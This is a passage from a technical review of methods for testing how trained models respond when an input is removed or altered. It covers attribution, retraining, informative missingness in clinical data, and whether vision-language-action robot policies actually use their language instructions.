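Averaging the predictions over many draws is riskier still. It brings the error in the two-input example down to 1.19, the same as for a model that adapts. But the model hasn't adapted, because the tester has estimated x1 from x2 and supplied the result. Covert and colleagues argue that this average is the only form of removal consistent with the rules of probability. That makes it a good way to measure information, but a poor way to find out what a particular model does when a sensor fails.

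Researchers disagree about whether attribution should use independent or conditional replacement. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for nearly every purpose, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement in risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on implausible inputs. Chen and colleagues found that independent replacement was better at identifying changes that would alter a model's decision about an applicant, while conditional replacement recovered more of the truly relevant genes from a model that used only a few of them. Independent replacement is a more direct test of whether a model ignores a channel, provided the tester checks that the new combinations of inputs are plausible.

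### Retraining after removal

Retraining avoids testing a model on unfamiliar data, because the new model is trained with the input already removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%.

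The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and the drop to 0.5% greatly overstated how much information the data had lost. Unfamiliar grey pixels may not explain the whole 63-point difference between the two networks, because the original network may also have relied on details that the new networks learned to do without.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. Hooker and colleagues generated 16 inputs, all containing the same random disturbance at different strengths. Only four also contained the signal that determined the answer. When they blanked the other 12 without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model after blanking inputs, its accuracy didn't fall until they began to remove the four informative ones. They concluded that testing without retraining had made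 uninformative inputs look important.

The formula for the data suggests that both tests were correct but measured different things. The best linear model uses all 16 inputs to subtract the shared disturbance from the signal, so blanking the twelve spoils the subtraction. After retraining, the model can cancel the disturbance using only the four informative inputs. Blanking therefore measured how much the original model relied on the other twelve, which was a lot, and retraining measured how much they improved accuracy, which was almost nothing.

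Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose behaviour they set out to explain. Hooker and Mentch found the same gap between the two kinds of test in data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked as important when they swapped its values in an already trained random forest, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new forest after the swap, probably because other columns supplied much the same information.

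### Phantom attribution in a dementia model

The model in the dementia study predicts whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months, as 91 of the 307 participants did. Kamalov always kept the memory scores and demographic details, hid the MRI scan, amyloid PET scan, spinal-fluid test and genotype in all 15 possible combinations, and compared five ways of handling the hidden tests.

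Kamalov calls credit given to an absent input phantom attribution and measures it as a share of all the credit:

phantom attribution = Σ over missing channels |φ| / Σ over all channels |φ|

φ is a channel's Shapley share, and the vertical bars denote its absolute value, which keeps positive and negative shares from cancelling. The next table gives the averages over all 15 patterns. Multiple imputation fills each gap with 20 plausible values estimated from the other inputs and averages the results.

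| How the model handles a missing test | AUROC | Phantom attribution, mean reference | Phantom attribution, background reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Mean with a flag | 0.897 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Learned placeholder | 0.893 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Deletion | 0.895 | 0.190 | 0.131 |

The score of 0.000 comes from the choice of stand-in values for inputs that the Shapley calculation has not yet added. The mean reference uses the training-data average as the stand-in. Mean imputation fills in the missing test result with the same average, so adding the test replaces a number with itself and the prediction can't change. The score would be zero for any model, however heavily it used the test when the result was available.

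The background reference replaces the missing input with values from actual participants and averages the resulting predictions. In a non-linear model, that average can differ from the prediction for an average participant. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% after a negative PET scan and 60% after a positive one, and half the scans are positive. The average prediction is 35%. If the model predicts 20% for a scan halfway between the two, replacing the missing scan with the mean gives a prediction 15 points lower than the background reference does, and that difference is attributed to the missing scan.

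So a model isn't necessarily ignoring a channel that gets zero attribution, or misusing one that gets phantom attribution. In the two-input example, the phantom attribution comes entirely from successful adaptation, because the model raises its weight on x2 to 1.9 when a flag marks x1 as absent. With x2 known and x1 drawn from the background, the model's average prediction is x2. Marking x1 as absent changes this to 1.9 × x2. Before x2 is added, marking x1 as absent leaves the average prediction at 0. The missing x1 therefore gets the average of 0.9 × x2 and 0, which is 0.45 × x2, or 24% of the total credit. In the model that doesn't adapt, the missing x1 gets no credit.

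Something similar may explain part of the credit under deletion and learned placeholders, which don't give the model an invented test result. Kamalov suggests that absence is informative, because PET scans and spinal-fluid tests are not missing at random in this cohort. But these models were trained on people with complete records, and channels were hidden at random, so absence could not have predicted the diagnosis during training. A change in how the models use the remaining tests seems more likely to be the cause, though the attribution scores alone can't confirm it.

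Kamalov's other results show that the models did use the hidden tests. Restoring a hidden PET scan moved the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, compared with 3% to 10% for the genotype. The AUROC did not reflect these large changes for individual patients, since hiding tests lowered it by only 0.015 to 0.028, depending on the strategy.

### When absence is informative

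In ordinary medical records, a missing result often reflects a doctor's decision, and a record with few tests suggests a healthier patient. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the amount of data in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia with the anaesthetists' standard rating of physical health, in which class 1 means healthy and higher classes mean sicker. Patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.

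A missing-input flag can itself help a model predict the outcome. Suppose doctors order a test for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 200 turn out to be ill, compared with 40 of the other 800. The flag alone separates a group with a 30% risk from one with a 5% risk. A model trained with the test results and the flag could therefore outperform a model trained without either, even if it never used the results. To measure the benefit of the results themselves, the reference model must also receive the flag.

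The same flag can spoil a removal test. If a tester hides the result of someone who did have the test and sets the flag to "missing", the model may treat that person as one of the 5% group. The prediction then changes partly because the flag misrepresents the doctor's judgement. Recording whether the test was ordered and whether its result is available as two separate inputs avoids this, because the tester can hide the result without changing the record of the order. Prompting a vision-language model to guess without the image is also a kind of flag, and the model may behave differently if the image is left out without saying so.

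Leaving out the flag does not necessarily hide the doctor's decision. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) points out that a code such as −1 for "no test" carries exactly the same information as a flag. It also proves that if doctors order a test partly because of the quantity it measures, the records aren't enough to work out how that quantity is distributed among untested patients. Without that distribution, no analysis of a single data set can divide the predictive information between the result and the decision to test. Weighting the complete records, as Choi and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the recorded variables explain which results are missing. The proof limits claims about the data, but a tester can still measure how one trained model responds when a result is removed.

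Developers can at least check whether a missing value predicts the outcome. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which develops a dementia risk score, sets out such a check for 500,410 participants in the UK Biobank health study. For each of 37 predictors, it tests whether a missing value is associated with later dementia, before and after adjusting for age, sex, education and other background factors. An association that remains after adjustment would be a reason to expect a missing-value flag to add predictive information of its own.

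Another check is to leave out outcomes that doctors may already have suspected when they ordered the tests. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on the blood tests of 3,905 patients. They filled in missing values, but the model received a separate entry for each day with a test, so it could still infer how often doctors had tested. When they excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the last test, the AUROC for death barely changed (0.696 against 0.697), but the AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Tests ordered on suspicion may account for some of that fall, although predicting further ahead is also harder. The exclusion can't remove the effect of closer monitoring that continues for months because a patient is already very ill.

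## Does the model use the input when it is present?

To find out whether a model uses a channel, a tester has to leave the channel in place and change its content. If the tester removes the channel instead, the model may also respond to the loss itself, as the adapting model did in the two-input example.

In a model with no randomness, changing an input's content can't change accuracy unless it changes some answers, and it can't change answers unless it changes the model's internal values. But internal values can change without changing any answers, and answers can change without changing accuracy. So if accuracy stays the same, the model may still be using the input, and a change in internal values doesn't prove that the input affects the model's answers.

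### How gains and losses cancel

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions about images. It gets 70 right with the correct images, and still gets 70 right after a tester swaps the images between questions.

| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the correct image | 58 | 12 |
| Wrong with the correct image | 12 | 18 |

The correct image helped on 12 questions and misled the model on 12 others, perhaps by showing a tempting but irrelevant object. If the model also gave a different wrong answer on 8 of the 18 questions it got wrong both times, the swap changed 32 answers without changing the accuracy.

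Counting the answers that change when the images are swapped can show that the model uses them. However, a model that samples its answers will change some of them even when it receives the same input twice, so the tester should first repeat the run with the correct images and count those changes as a baseline. The count can also miss an effect, because if the swap lowers the probability of the chosen option from 0.9 to 0.5, the answer may stay the same even though the model used the image.

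For a robot, the corresponding measurements are whether it completes the task, which object it goes for and what movements its network computes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made all three in *Encoded but Not in Control*. When they replaced the object names in LIBERO's long tasks with random nouns, the success rate of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, went from 92.4% to 94.2%. They also applied each network's final step, which turns internal values into movements, to the values at earlier layers. Changing the nouns while keeping the camera images fixed still shifted these intermediate predictions in all four models they tested.

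### Blank and nonsense instructions

Robots that follow instructions are a convenient test case because a tester can change the text while keeping the scene the same. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several models that control such robots a blank instruction. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, hardly changed on LIBERO's object suite. They report a significant loss only on the long suite, which they attribute to tasks with many steps needing more guidance. They conclude that the model in practice ignores language.

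Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for three models in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate with the instruction, then without it.

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.8% → 26.8% | 98.2% → 56.6% |
| Long | 94.5% → 85.0% | 85.2% → 15.6% | 92.4% → 71.6% |
| Spatial | 97.6% → 83.2% | 96.8% → 28.0% | 98.8% → 68.2% |
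| Goal | 97.9% → 10.0% | 95.8% → 3.4% | 98.0% → 10.2% |

The figures for OpenVLA-OFT fit the LIBERO-Plus account on the object and long suites, but not on the goal suite, where the model lost 88 points. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a similar drop there, from 98% to 12%. Fei and colleagues' own results with reworded instructions also suggest language matters most on the goal suite. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the reworded object tasks but only 53.2% of the reworded goal tasks.

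A single model can evidently depend on language in one setting and hardly at all in another. With reworded instructions, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together scored 98.5% on the object suite and 47.6% on the goal suite. The versions trained separately on each suite showed the same pattern. Separate training may have led the object version to do without language and the goal version to depend on it, but it can't fully explain a pattern that also appears with joint training.

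The other two models' performance dropped a lot even on the object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT's result shows that the scene is enough to identify the task. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, found that with blank instructions π0 averaged 25% and π0.5 averaged 50% across LIBERO, similar to the 19% and 52% in Fang and colleagues' tests.

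Some of this loss may occur because the blank input is unfamiliar, not because information is missing. SmolVLA, a smaller model in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, succeeded in 89.2% of object tasks with the correct instruction and in none of 500 trials with a blank one. It also failed every time with a one-token or irrelevant prompt. The model clearly relied on a suitable instruction, even though the instruction added little information to what was already in the scene.

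In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with nonsense strings such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot arm made nearly the same movements as before. When the instruction was correct but the salad dressing was missing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that such models replay memorised movements. Memorising works well on LIBERO because its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly.

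The nonsense test was a demonstration without success rates, and larger tests had more mixed results. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, success on the object suite fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for π0.5 and from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T N1.7, a similar model from NVIDIA. Meaningless or irrelevant text therefore often disrupts these models, but they still carried out the task they had learned for that scene in more than half of the trials.

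### Changing the image instead of the instruction

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. They trained a policy on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object towards a target. They then counted how often the arm ended up on the correct side of its starting point, which would happen half the time by chance. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and demonstrated movements, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

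| Image | Moved in the stated direction | Similarity to the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98% | 0.95 |
| Removed | 63% | 0.16 |
| Same scene, not matched to the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
| Taken from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that standard training doesn't tie movements firmly to language. Their experiment shows that the policy relied heavily on the image, but it may also have used the instruction. With the correct image, the policy moved in the stated direction 98% of the time. If it had followed only the image, an image from the opposite movement should have reduced that to about 2%, but the actual figure was 35%. The instruction may explain the difference, but so may the readings of the robot's own position, which were also left unchanged, or confusion caused by contradictory inputs.

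Comparing instructions gives more direct evidence. With the image removed, the arm's end points for different instructed directions were on average only 1.03 times as far apart as those for the same direction, so the instruction by itself had almost no systematic effect on where the arm went. The policy had trained only with images present, so it might still use language alongside a suitable image. Testing that requires changing the instruction while keeping the correct image.

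### Where instructions act inside a robot policy

In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced the effects of changed instructions inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both models, one part of the network processes the images and text, and another, the action expert, generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks and altered only the instruction, in five ways:

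| Change | Example or method |
|---|---|
| Synonym | A noun or verb becomes another with the same meaning |
| More general term | "Apple" becomes "fruit" |
| Reversed direction | "Left" becomes "right" |
| Absent object | The instruction names things found in no LIBERO scene |
| Empty instruction | All the text disappears |

They then used activation patching in the action expert, restoring the activations from the original instruction one layer at a time and measuring the change in prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted movement and the one in the demonstration. Activation patching takes a separate run for every layer and position, so they first estimated the effects from gradients (attribution patching) and then checked selected layers with full activation patching.

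In GR00T N1.7, language acted mainly in the first ten or so of the action expert's 32 layers. Reversed directions had their largest effects at layers 3, 5 and 7. The effects rose and fell regularly, which matches the design, since the action expert takes in information from the image-and-text part at every second layer and text at only every fourth. In π0.5, where the two parts share attention at every layer, the effects were more spread out, with the strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12.

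The layer-by-layer estimates are more reliable for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. They correlated with the full patching results at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Full patching did confirm that π0.5's early layers respond to language, and it often found larger effects there than the estimates had.

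Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little to one that used more general wording or named an object that wasn't there. A model may react weakly to rewording because it interprets both versions correctly or because it makes little use of the words. Naming an absent object helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model that needs the noun to choose its target should react far more to an absent object than to a synonym. In GR00T N1.7, the two had almost the same effect.

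The model probably identified the target from the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that LIBERO's constrained layouts may let a model use visual information to compensate for unclear language. The altered instruction also kept its verb and any directions, and π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs than to nouns. An empty instruction removes all of these language cues and is unlike the instructions in the training data, so the strong reaction to it may come from both the lost information and the unfamiliar input.

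Success rates on the same suite follow a similar order. π0.5 stayed at 94.2% with random nouns but fell to 78.6% with an unrelated sentence and, in Fang and colleagues' tests, to 71.6% with a blank instruction. GR00T N1.7 fell from 94.4% to 87.4% with random nouns and to 59.6% with an unrelated sentence.

Patching can show that an instruction influences the predicted movement, but here it can't show that the model interprets the instruction correctly, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If "left" is changed to "right", the prediction will differ from the demonstration whether the model follows the new instruction or is just disrupted by the change.

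These results count against the claim that the models ignore language altogether, but they are compatible with robots completing familiar tasks without it. Wulff and Cangelosi argue that a model can be sensitive to wording internally and still use vision to produce much of the same behaviour when the text is missing.

Jiang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to identify the object named in the instruction. The probe was almost always right, even though the robots usually went for a different object. But it read the network at the positions where the instruction's words had entered, so its success mainly shows that the network retained those words.

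Attention is also not a reliable guide to whether a model uses an input. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each input contributed to π0.5's movements through the network's attention layers. The instruction contributed 26% to 28% on LIBERO but only about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Yet random nouns in the instruction cut success on RoboTwin from 72.8% to 60.3%, while changing it by less than 2 percentage points on three of the four LIBERO suites.

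### One scene, two instructions

If every scene in a benchmark comes with only one instruction, success rates cannot show that a policy uses language. A policy that reads the instruction and carries it out would act the same as one that recognises the scene and performs the task that goes with it. Blank or nonsense instructions can reveal whether a policy relies on language in these scenes, but a policy that succeeds without language there might still use it in scenes where it has to choose between tasks.

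A scene with two valid instructions can separate a policy that uses language from one that ignores it. Suppose a robot could put either the soup or the butter in a basket, and it gets each instruction equally often. A policy that ignores language chooses the soup with some probability p, whatever the instruction. It succeeds in at most a share p of the soup trials and 1 − p of the butter trials, so its average success rate can't exceed 50%. With n equally frequent instructions, the limit is 1/n, provided that completing one task doesn't complete another. Asking one question about two images that call for different answers tests the use of vision in the same way.

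LIBERO's goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy that ignores language should succeed at most about 10% of the time. With blank instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.0% and π0.5 scored 10.2%. With instructions, both reached about 98%, so they must use language when it is present.

They may still treat an instruction more as a label for a learned task than as a sentence with a meaning, as OpenVLA-OFT's drop to 53.2% with reworded goal instructions suggests. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 trials in which it was instructed not to.

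A harder test pairs a familiar scene with a valid instruction that the model never received in that scene during training. Fei and colleagues' goal-replacement test changed both the instruction and the criterion for success, for example from fetching alphabet soup to fetching butter. The success rate fell almost to zero. The robots usually carried out the original task, for instance picking up the soup when told to fetch the butter.

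Jiang and colleagues found the same tendency with objects that the models had learned to handle in other scenes. When the instruction named a new target, π0.5 went for it in 13.0% of trials and for the old one in 86.5%. The new instruction disrupted the learned behaviour more often than it redirected it. π0.5 completed the original task in 69.5% of these trials, compared with 98.2% under the original instruction, but completed the new task in only 11.5%.

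Fang and colleagues tested whether the presence of a familiar object made robots less likely to reach for a new one. Across three models, the gripper touched the newly named object in 39.0% of trials when the familiar object was present and in 64.4% after they removed it. A less crowded scene may also have made the new object easier to reach, but the increase suggests that the models could often act on the instruction once the object they habitually reached for was gone.

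They also found a way to strengthen the effect of language without retraining:

adjusted action = action without instruction + ω × (action with instruction − action without instruction)

When ω is above 1, the formula magnifies any difference the instruction makes. If it makes none, the term in brackets is zero and the formula changes nothing. When π0.5 supplied both actions, average contact with the newly named object across four sets of tasks rose from 30.8% to 40.5%. The instruction was evidently pushing the arm towards the right object, but often too weakly to overcome the habit. For OpenVLA-OFT, contact rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so the instruction had little useful influence to magnify.

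Training on scenes that require a choice may prevent the habit from forming. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes where the robot could pick up any of several objects and only the instruction specified which one. They tested it on 100 new scenes, each with six objects of different kinds. The robot reached the named object in 74% of trials. When they kept each scene the same but named a different object, it reached the new one in 72%. A policy that ignored the instruction and chose an object at random would be right about 17% of the time.

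The contrast with π0.5's 13% in Jiang and colleagues' test suggests that the training scenes matter more than any fixed inability to use language. However, the two experiments also differed in robot, simulator and training procedure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scenes. Even after Zhao and colleagues' training, the instruction could determine which object the robot picked up, but not whether it tried to pick one up. When the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there, the arm still reached for something in at least 99% of trials and lifted an object in about two-thirds of them.

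## Does the model use its other inputs differently once one is gone?

A trained model's weights stay fixed when an input goes missing, but the remaining inputs can affect its output differently. In the two-input example, the adapting model's effective weight on x2 rises from 1 to 1.9 because x2 also substitutes for the missing x1.

### The best prediction for each set of available inputs

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020), in *NeuMiss networks*, extend this reasoning to any number of inputs. If y is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, the best prediction from an incomplete input is

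prediction = constant + Σ over available inputs (weight × value) + Σ over missing inputs (weight × expected value)

The expected value of a missing input depends on the available values and on which inputs are missing. If the inputs are jointly Gaussian and the chance that an input is missing doesn't depend on the missing values, this expected value is a linear function of the available inputs. Each available input then gets its original weight plus an amount for the missing inputs it helps to predict.

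That amount depends on which other inputs are available. Suppose we add a third input, x3, to the example, every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9, and y is the sum of all three plus noise. If only x1 is missing, the best weights on x2 and x3 rise from 1 to 1.47. If x1 and x3 are both missing, the best weight on x2 rises to 2.8. A model with many overlapping inputs can therefore adapt perfectly while changing its use of each one only slightly.

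Ideal adaptation can also mean using a remaining input less. If y = x2 − x1 + noise, the best weight on x2 falls from 1 to 0.1 when x1 goes missing. Under the XOR rule, X2 is useless without X1, so the best response is to stop using it. If y is the sum of two independent inputs, losing one doesn't change the best use of the other, so a model that doesn't react is already doing as well as it can.

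How a model should use x2 when x1 is missing also depends on why x1 is missing. Le Morvan and colleagues work out the best predictor for a sensor that tends to fail when its own reading is near a particular value. Suppose x1 usually goes missing when it is near 2, and the chance of failure falls off around 2 like a Gaussian curve with variance 0.19. The best guess for a missing x1 is then halfway between 2 and 0.9 × x2, and the best prediction of y is 1 + 1.45 × x2. A tester who removed x1 at random would see the weight on x2 rise by 0.45 instead of 0.9. The model might seem to adapt only halfway, even though it was responding correctly to the failures it had trained on.

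With d inputs there are 2^d combinations of available and missing inputs, which is over a million for 20 inputs, and each has its own best weights. In principle, a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data can learn them all, even if a constant fills every gap. In practice, ordinary networks can fail to do so even when flags mark which inputs are missing. Le Morvan and colleagues simulated 20 inputs with half the values missing and trained standard networks on 100,000 examples, with zeros in the gaps and a missing-input flag for each input. Adding layers did not improve the predictions. It did improve those of their own network, NeuMiss, which multiplies its internal values by the flags at each layer so that what it learns from one combination of gaps carries over to others.

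### Reweighting, reconstructing and switching

A model can reach a weight of 1.9 on x2 in more than one way. It can reweight x2, multiplying it by 1.9 instead of 1, or it can reconstruct x1 by computing 0.9 × x2 internally and adding the result to x2 in place of x1. Both methods give the same output for every input, so telling them apart requires a test inside the network. If the tester sets the internal value that normally holds x1 to 0, the reconstructing model's weight on x2 drops to 1, while the reweighting model's stays at 1.9.

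A model can sometimes reconstruct a missing input exactly from the others. In a standard electrocardiogram, lead III equals lead II minus lead I, so a model that loses lead III can recover it from the other two.

A model can also start using an input that had no effect on its output before. If x1 and x2 are identical, the model could compute 2 × x1 normally and 2 × x2 when the flag marks x1 as missing. Its error is 1 in both conditions, but its weight on x2 rises from 0 to 2. Swapping x2 between examples while x1 is present would not change the output, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the model can't use x2.

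### The change-of-slope test

A direct test for adaptation is to change x2 by a fixed amount, first with x1 present and then with x1 absent, and compare how far the output moves:

slope = (output after the change − output before it) / change in x2

| Data | Model | Slope with x1 present | Slope with x1 absent | Slope of the retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x1 + x2 + noise, correlation 0.9 | Uses x1 and adapts | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
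| y = x1 + x2 + noise, correlation 0.9 | Uses x1, does not adapt | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| y = x1 + x2 + noise, correlation 0.9 | Ignores x1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| y = x2 + noise, correlation 0.9 | No weight on x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = x1 + x2 + noise, x1 = x2 | Weights both and adapts | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The slopes separate the adapting model from the one that ignores x1, which have the same error once x1 is gone. They don't show whether a change was needed. The slope stays at 1 both for the model that fails to adapt and for the model with nothing to adapt to, and only the reference tells them apart. A tester can express partial adaptation as the share of the distance to the reference that the slope covers:

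adaptation = (slope with x1 absent − slope with x1 present) / (slope of the reference − slope with x1 present)

This is 1 for full adaptation and 0 for none. It is undefined when the slope with x1 present equals the reference's, as it does for the model that ignores x1.

Most classifiers pass their output through a squashing function that turns any number into a probability, so the same change in output can change the probability by different amounts. Suppose a one-unit change in x2 always adds 1 to the output before squashing. With x1 present, the output might go from 3 to 4, which raises the probability from 95.3% to 98.2%. With x1 absent, it might go from 0 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 73.1%. The effect on the probability is almost eight times as large, although the model treats x2 the same way in both cases. The tester should therefore compare outputs before squashing.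 If there are several possible answers, the tester should compare the difference between the scores of the same two answers.

Even before squashing, a good classifier's slopes should shrink somewhat when it loses information, because it should be less confident. Suppose the task is to predict whether x1 + x2 + noise is above zero. If x1 and x2 are independent, the ideal slope on x2 falls from 1 to 0.71 when x1 goes missing. If their correlation is 0.9, the slope rises from 1 to 1.74, whereas it would rise to 1.9 without this shrinkage. The reference's slope already includes the shrinkage, so it is still the right target.

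A slope can also change when the model isn't responding to the absence itself. For example, if a model multiplies x1 by x2, its slope on x2 equals x1, so a blank value of 0 for x1 makes x2 irrelevant. To guard against this, the tester can average the slope over many examples with x1 present, and add a third condition in which x1 is blank but the flag still marks it as present. In the two-input example, the adapting model's slope stays at 1 in that condition, so the flag must trigger the change.

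The change in x2 should be small because, at a correlation of 0.9, x2 typically lies within about 0.44 of the value that x1 predicts. Moving x2 by 2 while x1 stays fixed creates an implausible pair. Text has no natural unit of change, but a tester can make the same edit in both conditions, such as replacing one word of a question.

### Holding gates and attention at their earlier values

Many networks control the influence of each input with gates, which are learned multipliers, or with attention, which divides a total weight of 1 among the items the network has received. A tester can check whether these cause the change in slope by combining the slope test with activation patching:

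1. Run the model with x1 present and save the gate or attention values.
2. Run it with x1 absent, but force those values to stay as they were.
3. Change x2 and measure the slope again.

Suppose the adapting model multiplies x2 by a gate that rises from 1 to 1.9 when the flag is set. Holding the gate at 1 while x1 is missing brings the slope back to 1 and raises the error from 1.19 to 2. Setting the gate to 1.9 while x1 is present raises the slope to 1.9 and the error from 1 to 1.81, because the model then counts most of x1 twice. If holding the gate doesn't change the slope, the adaptation happens elsewhere, perhaps through a reconstructed x1.

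Attention can shift even if the model has learned nothing about missing inputs. If the text receives 40% of the attention and the image 60%, hiding the image raises the text's share to 100% because the network rescales the remaining attention. To keep the text's share at 40%, the tester has to prevent this rescaling.

An automatic shift can help or hurt. For example, a model that averages 2 × x1 and 2 × x2 predicts x1 + x2. If it leaves missing inputs out of the average, it predicts 2 × x2 when x1 is absent. When the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, its error is 1.2, almost the best possible. When they are independent, its error is 3, while keeping the weight on x2 at 1 would give an error of 2. The slope on x2 doubles in both cases, so a large change in slope or attention doesn't by itself show that the model adapted well.

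### Why attribution shares cannot show adaptation

When a channel disappears, attribution usually gives more of the credit to the remaining ones. That looks like adaptation, but it can follow from the arithmetic alone. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, provide a clear case. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, uses generative models to find a similar image and text for which the classifier gives a different answer. It then scores the four combinations of original and altered inputs:

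image contribution = v(image) − v(neither)

text contribution = v(text) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

v is the log-odds of the classifier's original answer, and the brackets list the inputs that are in their original form. Each share is the absolute value of one contribution divided by the sum of all three.

The method works well for identifying which input a model uses when both are present. On classifiers that Hasić and colleagues trained to depend on either the image or the text, it identified the correct input in all 100 test cases for each type, with an average share of about 88%.

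They then corrupted one input in steps of 10%, by replacing pixels with the background or masking words. The intact input's share rose towards 100%. Once the image is completely blank, the original and altered images are the same, so v(image) equals v(neither) and v(both) equals v(text). The image contribution and the interaction are then both zero, and the text gets 100% as long as it has any effect. Hasić and colleagues say that this happens "by construction" and doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence is stronger or the prediction is correct.

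In the two-input example, x2's share also rises by the same amount whether or not the model adapts. Suppose x1 and x2 are both 1 and their altered versions are both 0. With complete input, each contributes 1, a share of 50%. With x1 blank, x2 contributes 1.9 in the model that adapts and 1 in the model that doesn't, but its share is 100% in both. Its share would be 100% even in a model that had nearly stopped using it. The contributions are therefore more informative than the shares. If the tester uses the same altered x2 in both conditions, comparing its contributions is a version of the change-of-slope test.

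Shares are just as ambiguous when no input is missing. Hasić and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial multimodal model, on 47 dermatology cases with an image and a written description. The text's average share rose from 29.8% in the third of cases with the shortest descriptions to 52.7% in the third with the longest, while the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. The model may have used the image less when it had more text, but the image's share would also fall if its contribution stayed the same while the text's grew.

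### Measuring failed adaptation against a text-only reference

The change-of-slope test needs access to a model's outputs before squashing, and published studies rarely report them. A retrained reference gives a less direct measure. The loss of accuracy when an input is removed has two parts:

total loss = (complete input − reference) + (reference − input removed)

The first part is the benefit of the input, which adaptation cannot recover from the other inputs. The second is the model's shortfall against the reference, which full adaptation would eliminate. For the non-adapting model in the two-input example, the two parts are 0.19 and 0.81.

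Sui and colleagues report all three scores for their 27 combinations of architecture and data set. Their text-only references are well matched because they keep the image branch and feed it an empty input during both training and testing. Each data set has a yes-or-no task: deciding whether a meme is hateful, whether a chest X-ray and its report show a particular finding, or whether a sentence follows from a photograph or contradicts it. The next table shows the F1 scores averaged over the nine architectures.

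| Data set | Complete input | Text-only reference | Image removed | Benefit of the image | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 67.90 | 67.43 | 65.85 | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| IU X-Ray | 81.77 | 80.16 | 78.70 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| SNLI-VE (photographs) | 80.52 | 78.31 | 71.42 | 2.21 | 6.89 |
| All 27 combinations | 76.73 | 75.30 | 71.99 | 1.43 | 3.31 |

Failed adaptation therefore accounted for about 70% of the average loss of 4.74 points, and lost information for the other 30%. In the one combination that broke the usual order, complete input and the reference tied at 66.93, and the model without its images still came last. The largest loss, 20.29 points, came from a network that combines text and image through cross-attention, where each input affects what the network takes from the other. Lost information accounted for 4.79 points of that loss and failed adaptation for 15.50.

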